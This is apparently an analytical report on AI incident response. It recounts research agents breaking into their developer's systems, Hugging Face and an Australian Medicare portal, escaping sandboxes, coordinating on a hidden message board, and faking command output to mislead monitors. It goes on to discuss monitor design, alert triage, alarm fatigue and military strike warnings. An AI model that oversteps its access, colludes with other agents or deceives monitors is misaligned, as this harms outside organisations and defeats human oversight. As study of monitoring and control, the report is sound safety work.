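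The next alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day. Staff reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

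### Why repairing the server was not enough

After the 5 July alert, OpenAI's responders correctly worked out how someone had gained control of Artifactory and quickly closed that route. But they treated the incident as a fault in one server, while the agents that had exploited it were about to start work again. The new runs still included tasks the agents could not solve, and many of the agents used a model that had learned in training to look for ways around restrictions. The repair stopped protecting anyone once the agents found another flaw.

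OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That could mean nobody told the leaders about the message board, or that someone told them and they didn't see why it mattered. Better reporting lines would solve only the first problem.

The 27 June decision suggests that knowing about the message board would not have been enough to make leaders stop the test. If responders knew about the board that day and still let the test run, leaders who heard about it on 5 July might have done the same. Leaders could also have learned about the board from the storage that responders had preserved, which presumably still held the agents' messages. Anyone who read them would have found agents asking one another for help getting around the test. But the responders were trying to repair a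 server, and someone first had to see the messages as evidence about the model.

It was more a safety team's job to ask why the model was behaving this way and whether it would do so again. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

The staff could not fairly have been expected to predict the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and describes the combination of causes as rare. But the staff knew enough to restart the tests cautiously, because they had already discovered that agents in this test had taken over a server. Two days after that discovery, OpenAI approved a restart that led to tens of thousands of agents running at once. Starting with a few hundred and having someone read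 what they wrote would have delayed the results by a few days at most.

### Anthropic's longer delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took longer to disclose similar breaches. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement came three to four months after the earliest tests, though Anthropic may have discovered the breaches some time before announcing them. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began.

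The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and could match its evidence with OpenAI's. OpenAI did worse with the May activity, when its agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts. If nobody recognised that activity until the July investigation, it went unnoticed for nearly two months. A company that relies on its victims to detect attacks will take longer to find the less noticeable ones.

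### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the text the agents wrote while reasoning.

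Wijk and colleagues had to push OpenAI for some of this material. OpenAI first gave them transcripts that its staff had selected, eventually about 285, but they worked out that these covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI later supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search. In a sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 99 to agents in this larger collection. The final report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

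The investigators' report is not evidence of how staff handled the warnings. OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned reforms were outside the agreed scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed who received the May observation or why staff let the June test continue. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

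The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

They used the same model to search the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none of them did tell a human. The search may have missed some, but it would probably have found more if the behaviour were common. Many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, so they had the information to warn someone.

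The few agents that considered notifying someone gave practical reasons for not doing so. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, which only other agents read.

OpenAI could give agents an approved way to contact staff. This would take few resources, and one believable message before 11 July might have been enough. But the agents had not looked for a way to report, so it is hard to know how many would have used one. An agent inclined to cheat also has little reason to report cheating, so a contact channel would be a poor substitute for a separate monitor.

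### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main response is to have software read more of what its agents write. It already used such monitors on coding agents inside the company, but had paid less attention to training and tests. The expanded system checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, such as deception or getting around a safeguard. OpenAI describes these rules for what happens next:

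- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. This is a goal rather than a guarantee.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever responds may end the experiment.
- If the safety, security and research teams receive a page and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
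- OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers within a short time.

The third rule would require responders to show that an alert was wrong before letting a test continue. In June, the on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Paging several teams also makes it less likely that a security responder will close an alert that a safety researcher would have found alarming.

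Under the rule, staff could have paused the tests on 19 July well before the agents read the 956 passwords and keys at 14:43. Even if staff had used the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for checking, they would have paused the tests by 13:03.

How much it would have helped on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The scanning was real, so the alert was true in one sense, but a responder could call it false because agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would remove this ambiguity if it also applied to hacking tests.

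The rule would have changed little on 5 July, when staff did shut down the server. The damaging decision was to resume testing two days later, and the rule sets a deadline for pausing but no conditions for restarting. OpenAI plans to specify who may approve a restart. It would also help to require that person to explain why the agents misbehaved, since in July the company repaired the server without knowing why.

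Strict deadlines also become harder to keep if the monitor pages people too often.

### Would the new monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI published no test results for this claim, so outsiders cannot tell how many transcripts it ran through the monitor or how many harmless ones triggered an alert.

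The timing is plausible. Hugging Face's servers first gave up private information at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows several earlier events that a monitor could have flagged:

| Event | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 76 hours |
| They start a new message board | 61 hours |
| They begin sending requests to outside sites at scale | 44 hours |
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials with the others | 19 hours |

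A monitor could have missed everything on 8 and 9 July and still met the claim by sending a page in the first hours of 10 July. It would also have had many chances to flag an agent, because more than 50 found the main message board within a few hours, and some wrote about it with great excitement. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent, it would have flagged at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. But agents running on the same model write in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss many others.

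There are two reasons to be more cautious. OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this attack, and says hindsight made this kind of behaviour easier to find in old transcripts. An attack the designers already know about is much easier to catch than a new one. Suspicious behaviour is also hard to spot in ExploitGym, because agents that follow the rules constantly write about breaking into software. A monitor sensitive enough to catch the message board might have paged staff about hundreds of legitimate attempts.

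Accounts also differ somewhat on how far the agents could mislead a monitor. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to falsify records affected the logs its monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command appear to produce a false result. Both statements may be accurate, because the logs could faithfully record a faked result. The transcripts still showed the agents' preparations and reasoning, which gives a monitor a fair chance of detecting the fakes. But the investigators' software missed some of them, including those by the agent that had started the main message board.

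Paging staff at the right time helps only if they act. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the page OpenAI describes, but the test continued.

### The system's performance on 20 September

Less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, another agent got out of a sandbox. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent found a gap in the network restrictions that let it reach the live internet. It sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

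The monitor flagged the breakout within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). This is stronger evidence that the monitor works than OpenAI's claim about July, because the designers did not know about this breakout in advance. But the breakout was also easier to detect, since an agent searching for a person has no reason to look for gaps in a network.

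Stopping the agent went much worse. The training run should have shut down automatically but didn't, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this failure as a failed kill switch. Nobody stopped the run manually for more than two hours, or about two and a half hours according to Forkast.

| Stage | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the next alert | More than 11 days | About 15 minutes |
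| From that alert until staff stopped the agents | At least 5½ hours | About 2½ hours |

If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They probably did not need that long to decide whether the agent was online. The reviewer may have expected the automatic stop to work and not checked whether it had. Officers at Minab similarly relied on a check that Maven did not perform. A message confirming that the run had ended, or a second page if it had not, would guard against that mistake.

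An acknowledgement can also create a false sense of safety. The automatic stop that OpenAI planned in August was for unanswered pages. If a quick Slack reply counts as an answer, it could cancel the stop while the agent is still running. It is unclear whether that happened here, but the rule should depend on whether someone has stopped or cleared the agent, not just seen the alert.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. In its report of 25 September, OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it, but detection alone did not cut off its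 access, and the agent stayed online for hours.

OpenAI abandoned training of that model and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. This response was much broader than the one after the alert of 5 July, although the danger on 20 September was small compared with the takeover of a server, so the company had become considerably more cautious. On the day of the report, it confirmed that its models had also accessed information from US government websites. It had recently disclosed that they had disrupted an Australian one earlier in the year.

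Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart quickly or find the root cause. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the network gap and to carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither condition explicitly covers the automatic stop that failed, although the red-teaming could include it.

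## How many alerts people can handle, and how accurate they must be

On 20 September, a reviewer at OpenAI acknowledged the monitor's alert within three minutes. Someone who receives hundreds of alerts a day, nearly all of them false, is unlikely to react so quickly. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people respond to alarms for decades, mostly in laboratories, hospitals and factories, and only some of their findings apply to drone video and AI monitoring.

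### When most alarms are false

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. They found probability matching, in which people answer roughly the same share of alarms as they expect to be true.

Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random, they will catch about six true alarms and miss about 19. Answering all 100 would catch all 25, and answering none would save the effort of checking. If every check takes the same effort, one of those two policies is always at least as good as answering a random portion.

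Hospital staff call the gradual loss of response to alarms "alarm fatigue". A theoretical model of blood-pressure alarms shows how severe it could become through matching. If the alarm sounds whenever a patient's systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) falls below 90, the model predicts that clinicians will answer only 8.6% of alarms. The best threshold in the model is 77, which looks less cautious but produces alarms that clinicians answer more often. Real clinicians can look at the patient instead of choosing at random which alarms to answer, so the model's predictions may be too pessimistic.

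The students had another task to keep up with, so they were more like a drone crew or a strike cell than an on-call responder, whose main job is to deal with alerts. A responder can also open the transcript to check an alert, but that takes time, and a responder who has found nothing in the last 99 transcripts has an obvious reason to skim the next one.

Wickens and Dixon combined 22 studies in 2007 and found that people and automation did better together as the automation became more reliable. Below a reliability of about 70%, the benefit required disproportionate effort. That figure is a bad target for an AI monitor, because reliability in such experiments generally means the share of all judgments that are correct, including correct decisions not to alert. When harmful events are rare, a monitor can be right about 99% of everything it watches even though 99% of its alerts are false.

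### Relaxing when no alarm sounds

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which means taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not looking for ice while it is off.

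False alarms give people a reason to stop complying with warnings, while missed events give them a reason to stop relying on the system to warn them. Designers of safety systems usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer events, so users can safely relax when no alarm sounds but have little reason to hurry when one does. But in Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants didn't make the best use of the warning system's information, whether or not it was valid.

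The staff at Central Command who expected Maven to flag old intelligence had a problem of reliance. They took the absence of an alert to mean that the intelligence was current, but Maven had no such alert, so reducing false alarms would not have helped them. A company that wants to know how its own staff behave has to record both how often they act on true alerts and how often they look at activity that no monitor has flagged.

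### Over-trust in automated advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Its case studies include two American air defence accidents in 2003, which killed three people. In both, errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification combined with a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

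*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft's markings were partly or wholly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, they then saw an answer from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

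People switched to the adviser's answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They could switch only when the advice contradicted their first answer. If the adviser was wrong half the time, as the study's design suggests, that happened in about half of those rounds. People would then have given way in nearly half of the disagreements, even though the adviser was no more accurate than chance.

In the researchers' model, the chance of switching in response to an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who did badly during practice switched more than those who did well. A human analyst persuaded more people than an algorithm when both were described as well tested, but the algorithm persuaded more when both were described as still in testing.

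A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone doesn't show over-trust. Among people with low practice scores, the proportion of switches that improved the answer rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Horowitz (2026) expects knowledge and experience to make automation bias less likely over time. The experiment gives this some support, but also suggests that a little knowledge could make people more trusting at first. The experiment didn't assign knowledge at random, so it can't show what a training course would do.

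An Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no such deference. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera appeared near friendly troops. Some clips had labels imitating those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly.

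Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suggest in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that this holds in simple situations where people feel confident in what they see. But confident people can still be wrong. If the team's published estimates are read as an ordinary logit model, they imply that cadets who saw the higher-resolution version of one series of clips were right about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera, so most would have fired at the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, but apparently they didn't help.

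The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the two studies are compatible. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had a few seconds to judge, with the markings hidden, and took advice, while the cadets had a moving picture of one person and relied on what they saw. A commander listening on a radio and an on-call responder who reads only an alert's label are in a similar position to Horowitz and Kahn's participants, and risk accepting whatever the system reports. A drone operator looking at the screen is closer to the cadets and may ignore a correct alert.

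### The limits that control rooms use

Operators of refineries and power stations have long faced too many alarms, and their industries have set benchmarks for alarm rates. The main guides are EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. ABB, which sells control systems, summarises EEMUA's targets as fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. According to Chemical Engineering, both guides treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. IChemE, drawing on both, says an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

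Plants have often been far above these levels. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets EEMUA's recommendations beside typical figures from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Average alarms still active | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

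The targets are achievable, however. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covered 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that about a third met the target of one alarm every ten minutes. About another quarter had one or two alarms in the same period.

According to Chemical Engineering, these numbers come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides, so they are closer to informed rules of thumb than to measured limits of attention. They also assume alarms that are quick to interpret. An operator who sees that a tank is too full usually knows which valve to close, but a responder who learns that an AI agent has used an unexpected password may have to read pages of its reasoning before knowing whether anything is wrong.

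If each review takes ten minutes, one alert every ten minutes occupies a person completely, and any bunching creates a queue that never clears. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, spending exactly ten minutes on each. If reviews fill half the reviewer's time, an alert waits five minutes on average. If they fill 90% of it, the average wait is 45 minutes, already longer than the half hour OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. EEMUA's rate of one alarm every ten minutes therefore looks too high for AI monitoring, and one every 20 minutes per reviewer would be more realistic.

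For strikes, the number of targets matters as much as the number of alarms. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models and 5,000 with them. At the higher rate, if one target in 20 carried a warning, staff would face 250 warnings a day, or about one every six minutes around the clock. Manson told GZERO that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Warnings about targets already on file don't need an answer within minutes, so staff could spread that work over the weeks before a war, but not once strikes begin.

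### A day of alerts at an AI company

Suppose a company runs 200,000 AI sessions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The company could have people spend ten minutes reading each alert, or it could first run the alerts through another filter that keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Per day | Monitor alone | With the second filter |
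|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 17.1 |
| False alerts | About 2,000 | About 100 |
| Alerts to read | About 2,020 | About 117 |
| Review time | About 336 hours | About 20 hours |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 15% |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 2.9 |

Without the filter, the company needs 42 people who do nothing else for eight hours. The filter reduces that to three people but raises the expected misses from one a day to about three.

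Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many reviewers the company has and how much harm a missed session could do. The filter saves about 317 hours of reading and misses 1.9 harmful sessions, so reading everything would take about 167 hours for each extra session found. That might be worthwhile if a session could end in an attack on another company, but not if the usual result is as minor as a rude poem. The choice is easier for a company with only three reviewers. Without the filter, they could read about 7% of the alerts and, picking at random, would find roughly one harmful session a day, compared with 17 using the filter.

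The second filter may do worse on the monitor's alerts than on ordinary sessions, though the example assumes it does equally well. The harmless sessions that reach it are the ones the monitor has already flagged by mistake, perhaps because a customer was writing a thriller about hackers. A second filter built on a similar model may well flag them too. If it keeps half of the false alerts instead of 5%, reviewers will have about 1,017 alerts to read, which takes 170 hours.

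Mistakes can also cluster among the harmful sessions. If the misses are independent, missing all 20 in one day is practically impossible. But if the 20 sessions are copies of one agent using the same trick, the filters may catch or miss them together. In the extreme case, the company catches all 20 on about 85% of days and none on the other 15%. The average is still 2.9 misses a day, but on a day with 20 misses, a group of agents could do serious damage without anyone noticing.

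The second filter sees only the sessions that the monitor flags, so it loses nothing more if it would also have missed the ones the monitor missed. Shared misses do harm when the company uses two monitors as backups and lets either raise an alert. Monitors with miss rates of 5% and 10% would together miss only 0.5% if their misses were independent, but could miss up to 5% if they tend to miss the same sessions.

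### Making each alert more useful

The second filter above could grade alerts instead of discarding them. Each of the 117 alerts it keeps has about a one in seven chance of being true, compared with about one in 1,000 for each of the 1,902 it discards. Reviewers who can see those odds can read the first group immediately and the second when they have time. Control rooms similarly rank alarms by priority. According to ABB's summary of EEMUA, about 5% of alarms should be high priority and 15% medium, so that the urgent ones stand out. In the theoretical model of blood-pressure alarms, telling clinicians how severe the change was significantly improved their chances of rescuing patients.

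A number is also clearer than the pilot's "possible" at Uruzgan, which could have meant almost anything. But if only 2% of alerts marked 15% turn out to be true, reviewers will learn to distrust the marking. Checking the marking's accuracy is easy for common kinds of misuse and nearly impossible for an attack that has never happened. Even when the marking is accurate, six out of seven alerts in the better group are false, and a reviewer who slips into probability matching would skip most of them. So the company has to require reviewers to read the whole group, which it can do only if the group is small.

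Someone must also decide where to draw the line between the groups. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that designers have had no guidance on this beyond assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. They ran a laboratory experiment to measure what quality of warning people want. The assumption would be strange for a monitor watching for attacks, since a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a missed attack could do much more harm.

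Grouping related alerts is probably the easiest remedy when one event sets off many of them. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents found the message board within hours, and one alert listing 50 agents would help a responder more than 50 separate alerts. Grouping also shows a pattern that no single alert can, and 50 agents using the same board are more worrying than one agent acting oddly. But responders may miss something new if it is filed under a familiar heading. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and let the test go on. If the system had filed every later alert under that test, they could more easily have made the same judgment again.

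Alerts are easier to check when they include the evidence. If an alert gives only a label such as "policy violation, high", the responder has to open the transcript and search. If it quotes the agent describing how it got past a restriction and shows the command it ran next, the responder might be able to judge it in 30 seconds. At that rate, the 2,020 unfiltered alerts would take about 17 hours to check, less than the filtered alerts take at ten minutes each. Most alerts won't be that simple, and a short extract can mislead by leaving out the instruction that permitted the action. Clearer alerts also may not improve decisions, since the cadets decided no better when a clear picture came with a correct label.

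AI triage, in which a model reads the alerts first and decides which ones people should see, could reduce people's workload the most but has the least evidence behind it. In 2026, OpenAI's expanded monitor quickly flagged the September breakout, but the model that read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators tended to favor the agent. A triage model with that bias would discard the alerts in which an agent had the most convincing excuse. The only evidence that the new checks in Maven work is one unnamed person's remark.

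It is hard to measure how many harmful sessions triage discards. In the example, reviewers who read 100 discarded alerts a day would spend nearly 17 hours on them and find about one harmful session every ten days. Adding known harmful transcripts to the stream would give an answer much sooner. But if the planted transcripts were easier to spot than real ones, the system would look more accurate than it is, so the company would need people who can write difficult ones. The same test would show whether reviewers still notice harmful transcripts at the end of a long shift.

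### Automated warnings of civilians near a target

Lewis, who criticised the Kabul strike cell's narrow view, had already been working on ways for software to widen it. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, drew on several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They proposed four kinds of alert to start with:

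- **People entering the target area.** Software would look for additional people around the target and alert the operators, who may be concentrating on the target itself.
- **Changes since the damage estimate.** It would compare recent images with those that planners used to estimate civilian harm, and point out differences such as extra vehicles near a building.
- **Mistaken identity.** It would warn that the vehicle under watch is no longer the one the operators began following.
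- **Protected symbols.** It would recognise a red cross or red crescent and tell the operator or the chain of command.

Lewis and Ilachinski applied these ideas hypothetically to Kabul. An alert about people in the courtyard, perhaps with an automatic pause, might have given the team time to look again. They also suggested that software build a picture of ordinary civilian life around a target, because militaries record a vehicle's visits to suspicious places but have no similar process for places that suggest innocence, such as the aid group's office where Ahmadi's car spent much of the day.

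The first alert, for people entering the area, seems the most valuable, since civilians moving in just before an attack are reportedly one of the most frequent causes of harm in recent American operations. In Kabul, a short figure appeared about two minutes before the estimated launch. But a detector that reacts to any person would also have flagged the two adults the team already knew about, and in a city it would sound constantly. It would have to warn only when the number of people changed. Even then, the alert would usually be correct but wouldn't show whether the newcomer was a child or a fighter. The strike team would need a picture to decide.

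The second alert might have caught the new fence and playground at Minab, but only if someone had collected a recent image and linked it to the target. Many harmless changes, such as moved cars and new sheds, would also have to be sorted out. Starting with schools' most recognisable features, such as painted sports pitches, would probably give fewer and better alerts.

An emblem detector looks simpler, and Just Security calls it an achievable first step. But it would not have saved the hospital in Kunduz, whose roof carried only MSF's own logo. Just Security notes that software would have to handle many such logos. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that an enemy could misuse the symbols, and they present the detector as a safety net that prompts a check but does not determine whether a site is protected.

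Most public testing has been of that last proposal. Lewis and Ilachinski write that the Australian armed forces found it useful in field experiments, but they give no figures. UNSW (2023) describes related Australian work in which role players acted out battlefield scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. It also reports that vision software can sometimes fail when weapons are painted unusual colours. Lewis and Ilachinski use the Kabul case to illustrate the alert about people entering the target area, but they report no trial of it.

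Palantir demonstrated something close to it in June 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, one tool searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs. A second tool uses AI to detect civilians, including people passing through, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. Palantir's engineers gave the magazine no figures for how many civilians the software finds or how many of its detections are false. Because users choose the distance and the data, a hurried commander could search a small area using an old list and find nothing.

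Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula welcomes such tools but doubts they would apply in a war with China, which might involve tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them military sites far from civilians. Some of those targets would still be near homes, and the base in Minab was also a military site. Lauren Spink of CIVIC sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target. If the software halves the time needed for each check but commanders double the number of targets, staff will spend as much time on checks as before.

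Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. A useful test of civilian alerts would not be difficult to arrange. The blind viewing that would have fairly tested the Kabul video would also work here, using recordings of many strikes and giving alerts to only half of the analysts. The recordings should include many scenes with no civilians, and the analysts should have other work to do at the same time. Researchers could then count how many children each group noticed and how often the alerts interrupted a lawful strike, and check whether the analysts who saw an alert said anything.

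## Who receives an alert, and what happens if nobody answers

An accurate warning can go unread if it is sent to the wrong place. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a server belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for a day and a half.

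### From the Medicare portal to the Prime Minister

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. The agent found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics portal and took non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

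In November, the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the path of the warning. Times are Australian; in US time, the break-in happened on 18 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in during a review of old test and training runs. |
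| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, rates the impact "low" and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs Gallagher's advisers. |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office tells the Prime Minister's office. |

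Thirty-eight days passed between OpenAI's record of the break-in and the call to the Prime Minister's office, and OpenAI accounted for 29 of them. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it without an account or a password. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

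### A named owner

The simplest remedy for unread warnings is to assign each type of alert to a named person, who must either deal with it or hand it to another named person who accepts it. Services Australia's cyber operations centre works around the clock, and its staff could have started work on the flaw at 2:42 a.m., but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that was checked once a day.

An organisation can also be left out of an incident when no procedure names it as an owner. On 19 September, a member of Gallagher's staff texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had treated it as an ordinary cyber incident. The staffer suggested bringing the institute in, "as we will get asked when they were advised". If the agency's procedure had listed the institute as an owner of incidents involving AI agents, nobody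 would have had to remember to involve it.

This evidence comes from cases where ownership was missing, which is weaker than a comparison of organisations with and without it. The rule also requires backups who can do the job as well as the owners, or the system fails when one person is away, as the Russian hotline did at Deir ez-Zor. Someone also has to keep the list current, since a list with a departed employee's number may be worse than none because callers will waste time on it.

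### A second route, and the trial that tested one

Even a well-chosen recipient of an alert may be asleep, overloaded or unconvinced. A second route lets whoever noticed the problem take it to someone else. Hospitals have tested this more thoroughly than armies or AI companies.

On an ordinary ward, nurses notice that a patient is getting worse and tell a junior doctor, who may tell a more senior one. *Rapid response systems*, a medical review, explains that nurses traditionally had neither the authority nor the training to act on the signs they recorded, and that consulting up the hierarchy often takes hours or even days. In 1989, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a medical emergency team that ward staff could call directly. Hospitals with such teams give staff a list of triggers for calling, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140, and staff can also call if they are seriously worried about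 a patient.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *The Lancet*) reports the largest early test, the MERIT trial. The investigators randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and the other 11 to carry on as before. After two months of baseline measurements, the first group spent four months teaching staff when and how to call the team, using lectures, videos, posters and lists of triggers attached to identity badges. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

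| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new team | Hospitals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions combined | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the difference in outcomes was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.640). Staff had the authority to call, a written list of triggers and a number to ring, but they called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

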